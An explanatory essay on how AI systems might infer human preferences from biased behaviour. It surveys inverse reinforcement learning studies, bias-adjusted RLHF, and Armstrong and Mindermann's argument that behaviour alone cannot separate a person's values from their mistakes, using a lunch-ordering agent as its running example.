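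Shah and colleagues concluded that the gain from learning biases was much smaller than the loss from imprecise planning. They expected better networks to make learning biases more practical, and in the meantime recommended combining data with what psychologists know about particular biases.

A version of the second algorithm that skipped the simulated rational person recovered only 2.6% of the possible utility. Yet it predicted the optimal person's moves on new grids better than any other method, with 72% accuracy, against 64% for the full algorithm. So a program could again predict moves accurately without having learned what people wanted.

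The first algorithm would suit a lunch agent that also runs errands with a known goal, such as finding the office worker the cheapest train to Leeds. If she always underestimates how long it takes her to reach the station, the agent could learn that and allow for it when she plans a lunch across town. But it couldn't learn from train bookings whether she gives in to fried chicken. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people probably have different biases in different tasks, so it is a strong assumption that one planner applies across tasks.

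### How a bias can reveal a preference

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that a biased person's preferences are often no harder for a program to infer than a rational person's, provided that the program has the right model of the bias.

Suppose an agent knows that the man from the doughnut shop prefers the café, but not whether he prefers it by 1 point or by 5. If he were perfectly rational and never made a slip, he would go to the café every day in either case, so the agent could not learn which was true by watching him. But suppose the agent knows that temptation adds 3 points to the doughnut shop's appeal. The man then buys doughnuts if he prefers the café by 1 point and goes to the café if he prefers it by 5. The agent can tell which is true from a single lunch, because the man's choice now depends on how strongly he prefers the café.

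Known noise helps for the same reason. With a noise parameter of 1 and no temptation, he would go to the café on 73% of days if he preferred it by 1 point and on 99% if he preferred it by 5.

Misjudging the size of the temptation is less harmful here than ignoring it. Suppose doughnuts tempt him by 6 points, so he buys them even though he prefers the café by 5. An agent that assumes a temptation of 3 points would estimate his preference for the café at 1 point instead of 5, but would still send him there. An agent that ignored temptation would wrongly conclude from the same lunch that he prefers doughnuts.

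Chan and colleagues looked for both effects in simulations. They began with the standard calculation for rational planning, which values an action at its immediate utility plus the discounted value of the best next action. They then changed one part at a time. For example, changing the probabilities produced an optimist, and changing the discounting produced someone short-sighted. They tried eight departures from rationality, including softmax noise. Seven of these could reveal more about a person's utility function than rational behaviour did, if the departure had the right strength and the program was given 30 steps of behaviour. The exception was a model of how people perceive gains and losses.

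They found the same thing with a simulated driver who had to merge into traffic. The program tried to work out which of four utility functions the driver had, so guessing at random would give the true one a probability of 25%. The driver planned either three, five or seven steps ahead:

| Steps planned ahead | Log loss | Equivalent probability on the true utility function |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.690 | 50% |
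| 5 | 0.824 | 44% |
| 7 | 1.383 | 25% |

Log loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the program gave to the truth, so lower is better. The driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars regardless of her preferences, so the program learned practically nothing about them from watching her. The more short-sighted drivers also merged in most cases, but they swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. This was worse driving, but it gave the program better evidence of their preferences.

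Chan and colleagues found that a program that treated biased people as merely noisy could do worse than one that ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess. Programs with an approximate model of the bias did much better. In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough to do better than assuming noise. The program also did better than it did when assuming noise if it mistook one kind of short-sightedness for another.

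All of these people were simulated. A program can learn more from a biased person than from a rational one only if it has a precise model of the bias. Chan and colleagues suggest that people could be trained to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task to a robot. This might work for a driving simulator, but it seems less suitable for the lunch agent, which would have to ask the man to eat doughnuts to learn how much he likes vegetables.

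### Correcting too much

A system that knows the type of bias can still make things worse if it misjudges the size. In the original doughnut calculation, the man's lunches gave doughnuts an apparent lead of 1.39 points, and a system that subtracted 3 for temptation correctly sent him to the café. If temptation adds only 0.5, he really does prefer doughnuts, by 0.89. A system that still assumes 3 always orders from the café, so he loses 0.89 points per lunch. On his own, he would have gone to the café by mistake on only 20% of days, for an average loss of 0.18 points per lunch.

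The table gives the average loss per lunch for different true values of the temptation, with the same record of eight doughnut lunches and two café lunches in every row:

| True temptation | What he prefers | He chooses | System takes his choices at face value | System assumes a temptation of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doughnuts by 1.39 | 0.28 | 0 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | Doughnuts by 0.89 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.89 |
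| 1 | Doughnuts by 0.39 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.39 |
| 2 | Café by 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0 |
| 3 | Café by 1.61 | 1.29 | 1.61 | 0 |

The recommendation changes when the assumed temptation passes 1.39. A system that assumes 1.5 therefore orders the same lunches as one that assumes 3, while one that assumes 1.3 orders the opposite. If the system assumes 1.5 and the true value is 1.3, it orders the wrong lunch every day, but each lunch leaves him only 0.09 worse off. In this example the loss can never exceed the error in the assumed temptation, because a system that is nearly right orders the wrong meal only when the two meals are almost equally good for him.

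If the system is unsure how strong the temptation is, it should compare its average estimate with 1.39. Suppose it thinks the temptation is either 0.5 or 3. It should send him to the café only if it gives the higher figure a probability above 35%. At even odds, the café has an expected loss of 0.44 and doughnuts an expected loss of 0.81. An agent built by someone who worries a lot about temptation could easily start with a probability that is too high, and evidence from the lunches would not correct it.

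### When small errors have large effects

With two meals, an error in the model of the man produces an equal error in his inferred preference. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked whether this holds in general. They found that it does under one condition but can otherwise fail badly.

Their negative result applies when people choose from a continuous range of options. For any assumed model and any set of observed choices, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose utility function is very far from the one the program infers.

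A rough example of their construction is a customer who sets the spiciness of her curry on a slider from 0 to 1 and picks exactly 1. The program infers that she loves spicy food. In fact she hates it, but people who hate spicy food are intensely drawn to a tiny stretch of the slider around the setting she picked. The stretch is so narrow that the attraction hardly changes the overall distribution of their choices. The model of her is therefore almost perfect overall, but it is wrong at the setting from which the program inferred her taste.

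Real people are unlikely to have quirks at precisely the points that a program happens to observe, as Hong and colleagues point out. To exclude such cases, they assume that both the person's true choice probabilities and the model's are strongly log-concave in the utility parameter θ. This means that as θ moves away from the value that best explains a choice, the probability of that choice keeps falling, and at no less than a certain rate. They then prove that

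$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert\tilde\theta-\theta^*\rVert^2\big] \le \frac{2}{c}\;\mathbb{E}_s\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^*\,\Vert\,\tilde\pi)\big]$$

The left side is the expected squared gap between the inferred and true utility parameters. The right side contains the KL divergence, which measures how far the person's real choice probabilities π\* are from the model's, averaged over the situations *s* that she meets. The constant *c* is larger when her choices respond more sharply to what she wants. A more accurate model of the person therefore gives a tighter limit on the error in her inferred preferences.

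The doughnut example satisfies the condition over a limited range of preferences, so we can use it to check how tight the limit is. A program that ignores a temptation of 0.5 overestimates the doughnuts' lead by 0.5, and the formula gives a limit of 0.62. If the temptation is 3, the error is 3 and the limit is 12.7. The limit is useful for a small mistake but nearly useless for a large one, partly because *c* shrinks when someone almost always makes the same choice, since such consistent choices reveal little about how strong her preference is.

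The condition usually holds if an option that becomes less attractive as θ rises does not become attractive again at higher values. Someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla will not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets better. But Hong and colleagues also give a counterexample, a small grid in which going up is the best move when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Similarly, a person who takes the stairs might be either very keen on exercise or very afraid of lifts.

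They extend the result to two biases: false beliefs about what one's actions will lead to, and short-sightedness. For each, the gap between the person's behaviour and the model's is at most proportional to the size of the bias. But the multiplier can be very large. For false beliefs in the grids used in their own experiments, it is about 75,000, so the guarantee rules out hardly anything.

Their experiments are more reassuring than the guarantee. In grids and in *Lunar Lander*, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, the error in the inferred preference grew with the error in the model, without sudden jumps. One test used data from ten human players, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate these players, then had a second program infer the pad's location from the imitator's flights.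 The closer the second program's model came to the players' real behaviour, the more accurately it located the pad. This is one of the few tests with human data and a known right answer, although the preference was only for a position on the ground, which the experimenters had chosen.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, judge an inferred utility function by whether it is equivalent to the true one, rather than by its distance from it. They define equivalence in two ways. The looser definition requires only that the same behaviour is optimal for both functions, while the stricter one requires them to rank every possible way of behaving in the same order.

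Write *f* for the assumed model, which turns a utility function into behaviour, and *g* for the process that really produces the person's behaviour. Provided that *f* would give equivalent answers if it were correct, it tolerates *g* exactly when

$$g = f\circ t, \quad\text{where } t(U)\text{ is equivalent to }U\text{ for every utility function }U$$

In words, a person with any utility function *U* must behave just as the model predicts someone with an equivalent utility function would. The program will then infer the equivalent function, which does no harm.

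The wrong noise parameter passes this test, because tripling it has the same effect on choices as tripling every utility, which changes no rankings.

Any temptation, however small, violates the condition. If doughnuts tempt people by 0.5, someone who prefers the café by 0.2 behaves as though he preferred doughnuts by 0.3. The program would rank the meals correctly for most people, but the condition has to hold for every utility function.

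The two standards can disagree about which mistake is worse. In each row below, a program that assumes softmax choice with a noise parameter of 1 infers from the man's lunches that he prefers doughnuts by 1.39:

| What the program gets wrong | True lead of doughnuts | Error | Ranks his meals correctly? | Tolerated by Skalse and Abate's condition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His noise parameter is 3 | 0.46 | 0.92 | Yes | Yes |
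| Temptation adds 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.50 | Yes | No |
| Temptation adds 3 | −1.61 | 3.00 | No | No |

The wrong noise parameter is a bigger error than the small temptation when measured by distance, but it doesn't count as an error under equivalence because it preserves the ranking of the meals. That ranking is enough for picking a meal, but not for deciding whether a better meal is worth a longer wait.

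*Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), a summary for a general audience, compares the three standard models of human behaviour. The model that assumes people act optimally is highly sensitive to misspecification, while the softmax model tolerates at least a moderate amount. A third model, which assumes that people balance utility against keeping their behaviour random, falls between the two. None tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong assumptions about what actions lead to.

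That last result is compatible with Hong and colleagues' proof that errors of exactly these kinds have proportionate effects. Their proof limits only the shift in the inferred utilities, which is slight when the discount factor is slightly wrong. But a slight shift can reverse the order of two options that were almost tied, and Skalse and Abate count even one reversal as a failure. They found the result about discounting surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily.

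For someone deciding whether to trust a lunch agent, proportionate error is probably the more relevant standard, since confusing the order of two meals the person likes almost equally does little harm. This standard offers less protection once the agent uses the inferred utilities in new situations. Hong and colleagues limit the error in the utility function but not the harm from acting on it, because there are always environments where a small error about what someone wants leads to a very different outcome.

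Neither result covers every model a developer might use. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) provides necessary and sufficient conditions for a much wider class of models, which would let developers check a more realistic model before relying on it. It also claims that every model of human behaviour will always be misspecified to some degree.

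### Discounting suspect ratings in language models

Developers who use RLHF usually apply the softmax rule to people's comparisons of two answers, with one noise parameter for everyone. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, May 2026) gives each comparison its own parameter, so that comparisons that look biased have less influence.

One of their examples is the Linda problem. People read that Linda is 31 and outspoken, and that she worried about discrimination as a student. They then judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, which can't be more likely, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. If raters reward answers that make this mistake, the model they train will learn to make it too.

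Horter and colleagues first have a language model estimate *D*, the probability that a rater's preferred answer reflects a cognitive bias. They then set the parameter for that comparison, which they call β, with the formula

$$\beta = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(\theta-D)}}$$

Here θ is the threshold at which β falls to one half, and *k* sets how abruptly it falls. With *k* = 10 and θ = 0.5, for example, a preference with a 20% chance of bias gets a β of 0.95, and one with a 90% chance gets 0.02. The estimated chance of bias depends on the rater's answer as well as the question, so a rater who avoids the trap in the Linda problem keeps her full influence.

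The researchers tested the method on two sets of questions designed to provoke biases, one with 205 questions and the other, CogBias, with about 29,000. Each question came with a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers generated the ratings themselves instead of collecting them from people, and in the main test three in four ratings favoured the biased answer. They used these ratings to train a reward model, which scores answers, and then trained a language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

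For comparison, they trained models on the same ratings with β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, or chosen at random for each question. The table shows how often models gave the correct answer on CogBias for different proportions of biased ratings:

| Biased ratings for each unbiased one | β fixed at 1 | β adjusted for each rating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

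The same language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before this training. After training with three biased ratings for every unbiased one and β fixed at 1, it was wrong about 98% of the time, although only 75% of the ratings were wrong. The training magnified the bias, as the face-value system did in the doughnut example. The other fixed values of β and the random one did no better. This makes sense, because lowering β equally for every rating does not change which answers the majority of ratings favour.

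A second language model improved from 45.8% to 60.0% with the new method. On the small set of questions, the method reached 49.2% and the baselines about 10%. However, the test had only 21 questions, and the method's lead over the untrained model was not statistically significant. A separate test of truthfulness showed no significant loss of general ability.

The method's success depends on whether the judge can recognise the bias. Correct answers rose by over 80 percentage points relative to the baseline for the 21 types of bias on CogBias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by no more than one point for the four types it identified less than 55% of the time. To improve the judge's accuracy, Horter and colleagues used 20 labelled examples of each bias to find the types on which it was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts on those. They also chose *k* and θ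 by checking which values best separated correct answers from biased ones.

A developer could do the same for the Linda problem, which has a correct answer, but a choice of lunch does not. To discount the office worker's thumbs-up for fried chicken, the judge would have to decide that she was giving in to temptation and not just enjoying her lunch. The researchers recognise the risk of paternalism and reply that they reinterpret ratings only where decades of psychology have shown that people reason badly. This defence is good for errors of probability but weaker for hyperbolic discounting, which they also mention as a source of biased ratings.

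The method also makes less use of bias than Chan and colleagues would. It treats a suspect rating as noise and mostly ignores it, whereas a model of the bias could infer what the rater wanted from the particular mistake they made. But such a model has to specify how each bias affects people's choices, while Horter and colleagues only need to know that a bias is probably present. Because getting those details wrong is so harmful, it may be reasonable to discard some evidence to avoid having to specify them.

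### What raters believe about the system

Even a rater who reasons perfectly can mislead a system if she is wrong about what it can do. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two video clips of a self-driving car, one showing it on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road inland. A rater who thinks the car drives perfectly will prefer the cliff road because it is quicker. If the trained car turns out to be a little clumsy, it will have learned to take the road where a small mistake can be fatal.

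Standard RLHF models assume that raters judge only what happens in the clip, or that they judge each action as if the car will drive optimally afterwards. Dandekar and colleagues replace these assumptions with the rater's own belief about how the car will drive. They prove that, in a simple setting without noise, the harm from a false belief is at most the size of the rater's error in judging how good an action is, divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, the harm is at most ten times the error.

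They then simulated an agent on a small grid with a goal and two cliff squares. The agent moved at random some of the time, and the simulated rater might be wrong about how often. The table shows the agent's average score after training:

| Rater assumes random moves | Agent really makes 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
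| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

In three of the four columns, the agent scored best when the rater had an accurate belief about it. The exception was the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which scored better when the rater thought it was perfect. An accurate belief also gave only a small advantage in the 30% column. Inaccurate beliefs most clearly hurt the perfect agent, whose score fell by more than half whenever the rater underestimated it.

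Dandekar and colleagues tested whether real raters think about ability at all. They showed people pairs of clips from a driving simulator, one faster and one more cautious, but both showing legal driving. Some participants had first watched the car drive well, some had watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some had watched neither. Among the 138 people analysed, 46 in each group, those who had seen the crashes preferred cautious driving more than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. Neither of these groups differed significantly from the people who had seen no video. The researchers counted only answers given with extreme confidence, so the size of the effect among ordinary raters is uncertain.

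The study used driving clips rather than a language model's answers, but a lunch agent could run into the same problem. The office worker might turn down its offer to arrange a catered lunch for twelve because she dislikes the caterer or because she expects the agent to get the order wrong. An agent that considered only her tastes would stop suggesting the caterer in either case.

Her false belief about the agent is easier to correct than a temptation. Dandekar and colleagues recommend telling raters about a system's known limitations and regularly showing them how its current version behaves. The examples should be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could steer the ratings. If the agent showed her its last ten group orders, including the two that went wrong, it would correct her false belief and so would not need to model it.

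## Can behaviour alone show which choices are mistakes?

Carla has promised to clean the house, but a friend invites her to a party at the last minute and she goes. This case troubled Evans when he spoke to Davey, because Carla may have acted on a bias or may value living for the moment.

Both explanations fit Carla's behaviour. She may value the party at 3 and a clean house at 5, with the excitement of the invitation briefly adding 4 to the party's appeal. Or she may value the party at 7 and feel no temptation. Either way, the party scores 7 against 5 and she goes to it. An agent handling her messages should decline the invitation in the first case and book her a taxi in the second.

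Watching her for longer may not show whether going was a mistake. If she apologises the next day, she may regret going, or she may only be polite. If she turns off her phone the next time she plans to clean, temptation looks more likely, though she may just want some quiet. Evidence of this kind helped to separate the explanations of Beth's detour around the doughnut shop only because the researchers had decided beforehand which biases she could have. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that without such assumptions, an observer cannot use behaviour to rule out anything a person might want.

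### One man, four explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a planner-reward pair, in which her planner *p* turns her utility function *R* into behaviour. A pair fits a person if

$$p(R) = \pi$$

where π is her policy, meaning what she would do in every situation she could meet. They assume that the observer already knows the whole of π. It can predict everything she will do, so it has nothing left to learn by watching her.

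Take a man simpler than Carla, who eats doughnuts every day and never goes to the café. At least four pairs fit him:

| Account of the man | Utility of doughnuts | Utility of café | How he chooses | What an agent should order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect chooser | 1 | 0 | Takes what he wants most | Doughnuts |
| Perverse chooser | −1 | 0 | Takes what he wants least | Café |
| Creature of habit | 0 | 0 | Takes doughnuts whatever he wants | Either |
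| Tempted | 0 | 1 | Takes what he wants most after temptation adds 3 to doughnuts | Café |

The first three are "degenerate" pairs, which can explain anybody's behaviour in the same mechanical way. The perfect chooser gives a value of 1 to whatever he does and 0 to everything else. The perverse chooser hates everything he does, so looking before he crosses the road implies that he wants to be hit by a car. The creature of habit has no preferences, and his planner is a list of his actions.

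More generally, any behaviour is compatible with any utility function, because a planner could ignore the utility function and always produce the observed behaviour.

Researchers already knew of two milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. First, if a person chooses perfectly, doubling every utility changes neither her choices nor her ranking of the options, so this ambiguity is harmless. Second, several utility functions may explain what a perfect chooser does in one setting, but observing her in enough other settings narrows them down. The ambiguity between planners is worse because the complete policy already covers every setting, so further observation cannot resolve it.

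The same difficulty appears if a program tries to reason with probabilities. To judge how well a utility function explains someone's behaviour, it has to average over the planners she might have:

$$P(\pi \mid R) = \sum_p P(\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p)$$

The program cannot calculate this without *P(p)*, the probability it assigns to each planner before it has any data. Assuming softmax choice with a known noise parameter means assigning one planner a probability of 1. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the problem to David Hume's argument that no statement about what ought to be follows from statements about what is.

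#### Would it help to look inside her head?

A brain scan good enough to reveal how someone decides would rule out many planners, but the observer would still have to say which parts of the process are the person's preferences. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* illustrates this with a machine whose whole program is known. It presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses a second button until the outsider presses the switch again. The machine may always want the first button, with the switch overriding that preference like coercive brain surgery. It may always want the second, with the switch freeing it from an obligation. Or the switch may change which button it enjoys.

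Carla's invitation works like the switch. It may have overridden what she wanted, freed her from a chore or changed her mind, and a full description of the mechanism is compatible with all three. In a talk, Armstrong made the same point about a diagram of an agent with separate boxes for its knowledge and its preferences. If somebody erased the labels, an observer might not be able to put them back. Daniel Filan, in the audience, suggested that a preference is more than something in the head that affects decisions. For example, someone who prefers a thing is more inclined to choose it. Armstrong agreed that researchers need a richer definition, and said that assumptions about structure rule out "huge amounts of possibilities" but don't go far enough.

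### What an agent could lose

An agent that cannot tell which pair is right might look for a cautious policy that does tolerably well whatever the man wants. No such policy exists. Regret is the gap between how well the agent's orders serve someone and how well the best possible orders would. Write ρ for the agent's policy. Then

$$\max_{R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho, R) \;\ge\; \frac{1}{2}\,\max_{\rho',\,R}\,\mathrm{Reg}(\rho', R)$$

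Whatever the agent does, its regret under some utility function is at least half the worst regret that any policy could incur. Armstrong and Mindermann took this bound from work by Tom Everitt and colleagues on systems that receive false reward signals.

Suppose utilities run from −1 to 1, as they do in the proof. With two meals, the worst possible regret is 2, which the agent incurs if it orders a meal worth −1 when the other was worth 1. An agent that always orders doughnuts, or always orders from the café, risks the full 2. Choosing by coin toss halves the worst expected regret to 1. Randomising helps less when the menu is longer. With ten meals, one worth 1 to the man and nine worth −1, an agent that picks at random has an expected regret of 1.8, or 90% of the worst case, and no other policy can guarantee less.

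The bound covers every possible utility function, including implausible ones that favour being run over. It therefore describes what the agent cannot rule out, but does not estimate how much a real agent would probably lose with a real customer.

### Why simple explanations do not settle it

Scientists face a similar problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. The idea of a perverse chooser seems needlessly complicated, so one might expect this rule to exclude it.

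Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the thing in question. They then show how to turn any pair that fits the man into a degenerate one:

1. Start with the simplest pair that produces his behaviour, whatever it is.
2. Apply its planner to its utility function. The result is his policy.
3. Write a new utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the policy does and 0 to everything else.
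4. Add a planner that takes the option with the highest number.

Steps 2 to 4 need only a few lines of code, and the number of lines doesn't depend on how complicated the man is. The perfect-chooser pair is therefore at most slightly longer than the simplest pair. Similar recipes produce the perverse chooser and the creature of habit. The perverse chooser is no more complicated than the perfect one, because a program that finds the lowest number on a list is no longer than one that finds the highest.

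They also show that any pair has a mirror image. Reverse the sign of every utility, then have the planner reverse it back before it does anything else, and the behaviour is unchanged:

$$(-p)(-R) = p(R)$$

The tempted man's behaviour also fits the opposite account, in which he prefers doughnuts, gets his own preference backwards, and ends up with doughnuts only because temptation pulls him to them. This account is absurd, but describing it takes at most a few more symbols. Simplicity alone therefore gives little or no reason to choose a sensible account of what someone wants over its opposite.

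#### What is proved and what is argued

The paper's title makes a stronger claim than its proofs do:

| Claim | Status |
|---|---|
| Any utility function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner | Proved |
| No policy is safe for every utility function | Proved |
| Degenerate pairs are nearly as simple as the simplest pair | Proved, if the programming language is "reasonable" |
| A pair and its mirror image are about equally simple | Proved, on the same condition |
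| The pair that people would find sensible is more complex than these | Argued, but offered only as a conjecture |

The argument depends heavily on the last claim. In the standard way of turning simplicity into probability, each extra bit of program halves the probability of an explanation. A pair that is 20 bits longer than its rival is therefore about a million times less probable, even though 20 bits is tiny compared with a program that describes a human being. So if one pair is "nearly as simple" as another, either could still be far more probable. If the sensible pair were the shortest way to produce the man's behaviour, and each degenerate pair were built from it by adding 20 bits, Occam's razor would pick the sensible one, and everything proved about the degenerate pairs would still be true.

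Armstrong and Mindermann give three reasons to think that the sensible pair is not the shortest. One is that it must specify the strength of every bias in every situation. In one experiment, asking people to think of the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible pair would have to get such differences right. This argument shows that the sensible pair is complex, but not that other pairs are shorter, because any program that reproduces people's behaviour has to include the same differences.

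A better reason is that people disagree about which behaviour is mistaken. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais-type choices, participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side. Americans and Indians explained the same actions differently. If a person's behaviour doesn't settle whether a pattern is a mistake, each verdict is extra information. A hundred yes-or-no verdicts could add up to 100 bits, enough to make the sensible pair extremely improbable. The degenerate pairs need no verdicts because they treat every action alike. But a short rule such as "advance choices count for more" might settle most of the hundred verdicts at once.

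Their remaining reason, which they call indicative but not a proof, is that people have looked for a simple account of human rationality for thousands of years without finding one. The second reason makes the conjecture plausible but doesn't prove it.

The argument might also prove too much, since physicists manage well with simplicity even though someone could split the history of the universe into laws and starting conditions in equally silly ways, for instance by putting the whole history into the laws. But a physicist who could predict the result of every possible experiment would have most of what she wanted, however her theory separated laws from starting conditions, while an agent that could predict everything the man would ever do still would not know what to order for him.

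#### Does the programming language matter?

The length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair is the single character "0" and every other pair takes millions of characters, and the claims about simplicity would then be false. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude such languages by requiring that a few basic operations be short to write, such as applying a planner to a utility function, finding the largest number on a list or changing a sign. This condition is mild, since every ordinary programming language meets it. There is no generally accepted definition of a reasonable language, but the doubts mostly concern strange languages that people would use only if they already knew which answer they wanted.

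A different limitation matters more for machine learning. In an introductory note to Armstrong's essay, Rohin Shah, who later led the experiments on learning the planner, pointed out that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and does not clearly extend to regularisation, the methods engineers use to push models towards simpler solutions. He still thought the proof suggested that these methods would fail too.

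### The easy goal inference problem

Paul Christiano had earlier posed a version of the same challenge. In his version, a computer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any possible sequence of observations. The "easy goal inference problem" is to find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what that person wants. It is easy only in that it removes the practical obstacles. Christiano thought the problem was still far from solved, and that it would stay very hard even if the person made simple decisions in a toy universe.

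His table is the same as Armstrong and Mindermann's policy, and their theorem shows why it is not enough. Judging what is "reasonable" requires a standard that the table does not contain. Christiano suspected that progress in cognitive science was more likely to show that the question "wasn't well defined" than to answer it. If scientists did find a principled answer to what the human brain optimises, he thought it would most probably be something like reproductive success, which is not what the man with the doughnuts wants.

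Shah published Christiano's and Armstrong's essays in a series on how AI systems might learn what people value. In his introduction to Christiano's, he wrote that working out how people are biased seems very hard even with infinite data. In his note on Armstrong's, he summarised the answer to whether a program could learn the biases along with people's values: "Not without more assumptions". In his own experiments, he added assumptions, such as that people are close to optimal.

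### How do people manage it?

People judge one another's mistakes every day. Most of Carla's friends would have an opinion about the party, and many of them would agree. The theorem applies to human observers as well as computers, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, because they concern what counts as a preference or a mistake. One example is that people usually satisfy their own preferences better than they would by acting at random.

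A few such assumptions can rule out many explanations of behaviour. In the comments on Armstrong's essay, one reader described going to the kitchen, picking up a knife and making a sandwich instead of stabbing himself. He thought this one act was enough to reject the perverse chooser, who would have wanted to be stabbed, and the creature of habit, who would not have minded. He argued that proving some assumptions are needed is not much of an argument against inverse reinforcement learning if plenty of obvious ones are available.

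Armstrong replied that any particular utility function is easy to reject, but that a vast number of others remain, many of them simpler than the sensible one. He thought that anyone who added enough examples to exclude them all would by then have written the sensible one by hand. He did not want to abandon inverse reinforcement learning, and described his later research as an attempt to get around his own impossibility result.

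The reader's argument seems to work for lunch. The assumption that people usually do better than chance rules out the perverse chooser and the creature of habit. That leaves the perfect chooser and the tempted man. The assumption that choices made in advance count for more would distinguish between them if the man ever ordered the night before. These two assumptions give the agent a usable answer, and if a third assumption turns out to be wrong, the agent can send a different lunch the next day.

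The assumptions are less dependable in unfamiliar situations. Another reader asked what would happen if, for reasons nobody yet understands, human actions were making a terrible future more likely than random actions would. A system that assumed people do better than chance would infer that they want that future. Carla's party presents a smaller problem, because her friends might all accept that promises and spontaneity matter and still disagree about this promise and this party. Which standard should decide such cases is a separate dispute.

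Developers already build normative assumptions into systems, often without noticing. Armstrong's talk describes a programmer whose clickbait filter removes an article. She says the article is obviously not clickbait and patches the bug. In Armstrong's view, she has added her own values to the program rather than corrected an objective error, and this mostly works because people's values are so similar. The models of temptation and forgetfulness described earlier also contain normative assumptions, though more explicit ones.

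Even taking people at their word requires an assumption. If Carla says "I shouldn't have gone", the remark is itself behaviour, and someone who always acted against her own preferences would say it only if she was glad she went. A developer who treats the remark as evidence of regret has assumed that people mostly mean what they say. That assumption is reasonable and much easier to state than a theory of temptation, but no record of Carla's behaviour could establish it.

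#### Does an agent need the whole answer?

The theorem concerns complete utility functions, but an agent rarely needs one. The perfect chooser and the tempted man disagree about doughnuts, but both would rather have lunch at noon than at three, pay less for the same meal and avoid food poisoning. An agent can act on the preferences that all the sensible explanations share and leave the rest to the person. If it cannot tell whether Carla is giving in to temptation, it can show her the invitation and remind her that she had planned to clean. A reader of Christiano's essay proposed a similar default of protecting people's ability to choose for themselves whenever their preferences are unclear, even if the system then satisfies those preferences less well.

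This still requires normative assumptions, since somebody has to decide which explanations are sensible enough to consult, but it requires far fewer. The agent only has to exclude the perverse chooser, not decide exactly how much of Carla's enjoyment of parties is a weakness. The approach helps less when the sensible explanations disagree about the agent's options and the agent cannot wait for Carla.

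### Do language models supply the missing assumptions?

Armstrong said in his talk that he hoped programs would one day use the enormous psychological literature on bias. He said they could not do so yet because the literature was "basically just text", and a program would need a critical mass of assumptions before it could use statements that one thing is a bias and another isn't. He guessed that the first 2% of the work might be the hardest.

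Language models have since learned from that text, and from many novels, advice columns and arguments about who was in the wrong. This also changes which descriptions count as simple. "He wants the café but gives in" may be a shorter description of the man relative to a model that has learned people's judgements about temptation than it would be in an ordinary programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof would still hold, but the model would already contain the normative assumptions, and we would need to ask whether they are good ones.

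Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested this in two ways. In the first test, models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, in 9,831 problems that at least 15 people each had answered. The researchers compared the predictions with the real choices and with a simple rule, which is to take the gamble with the higher expected value. They asked the models either to answer at once or to reason step by step:

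| Who or what | Correlation with the expected-value rule | Correlation with people's real choices |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.48 | n/a |
| GPT-4o, answering at once | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o, reasoning first | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, answering at once | 0.41 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, reasoning first | 0.93 | 0.64 |

When the models reasoned, they predicted that people would follow the rule almost every time, but people follow it less often. Liu and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to predict what monkeys would choose, and those predictions were closer to the human choices than its predictions about people were. The researchers suggest that training may partly explain this, since authors and editors remove many errors from text before publishing it.

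In this test, "rational" means only maximising expected value. Someone who takes a certain $5 over a 50% chance of $11 fails that standard but may simply dislike risk, which few people would call a mistake. The test therefore shows that the models misjudged how people choose, but it is weaker evidence that they overlooked people's errors.

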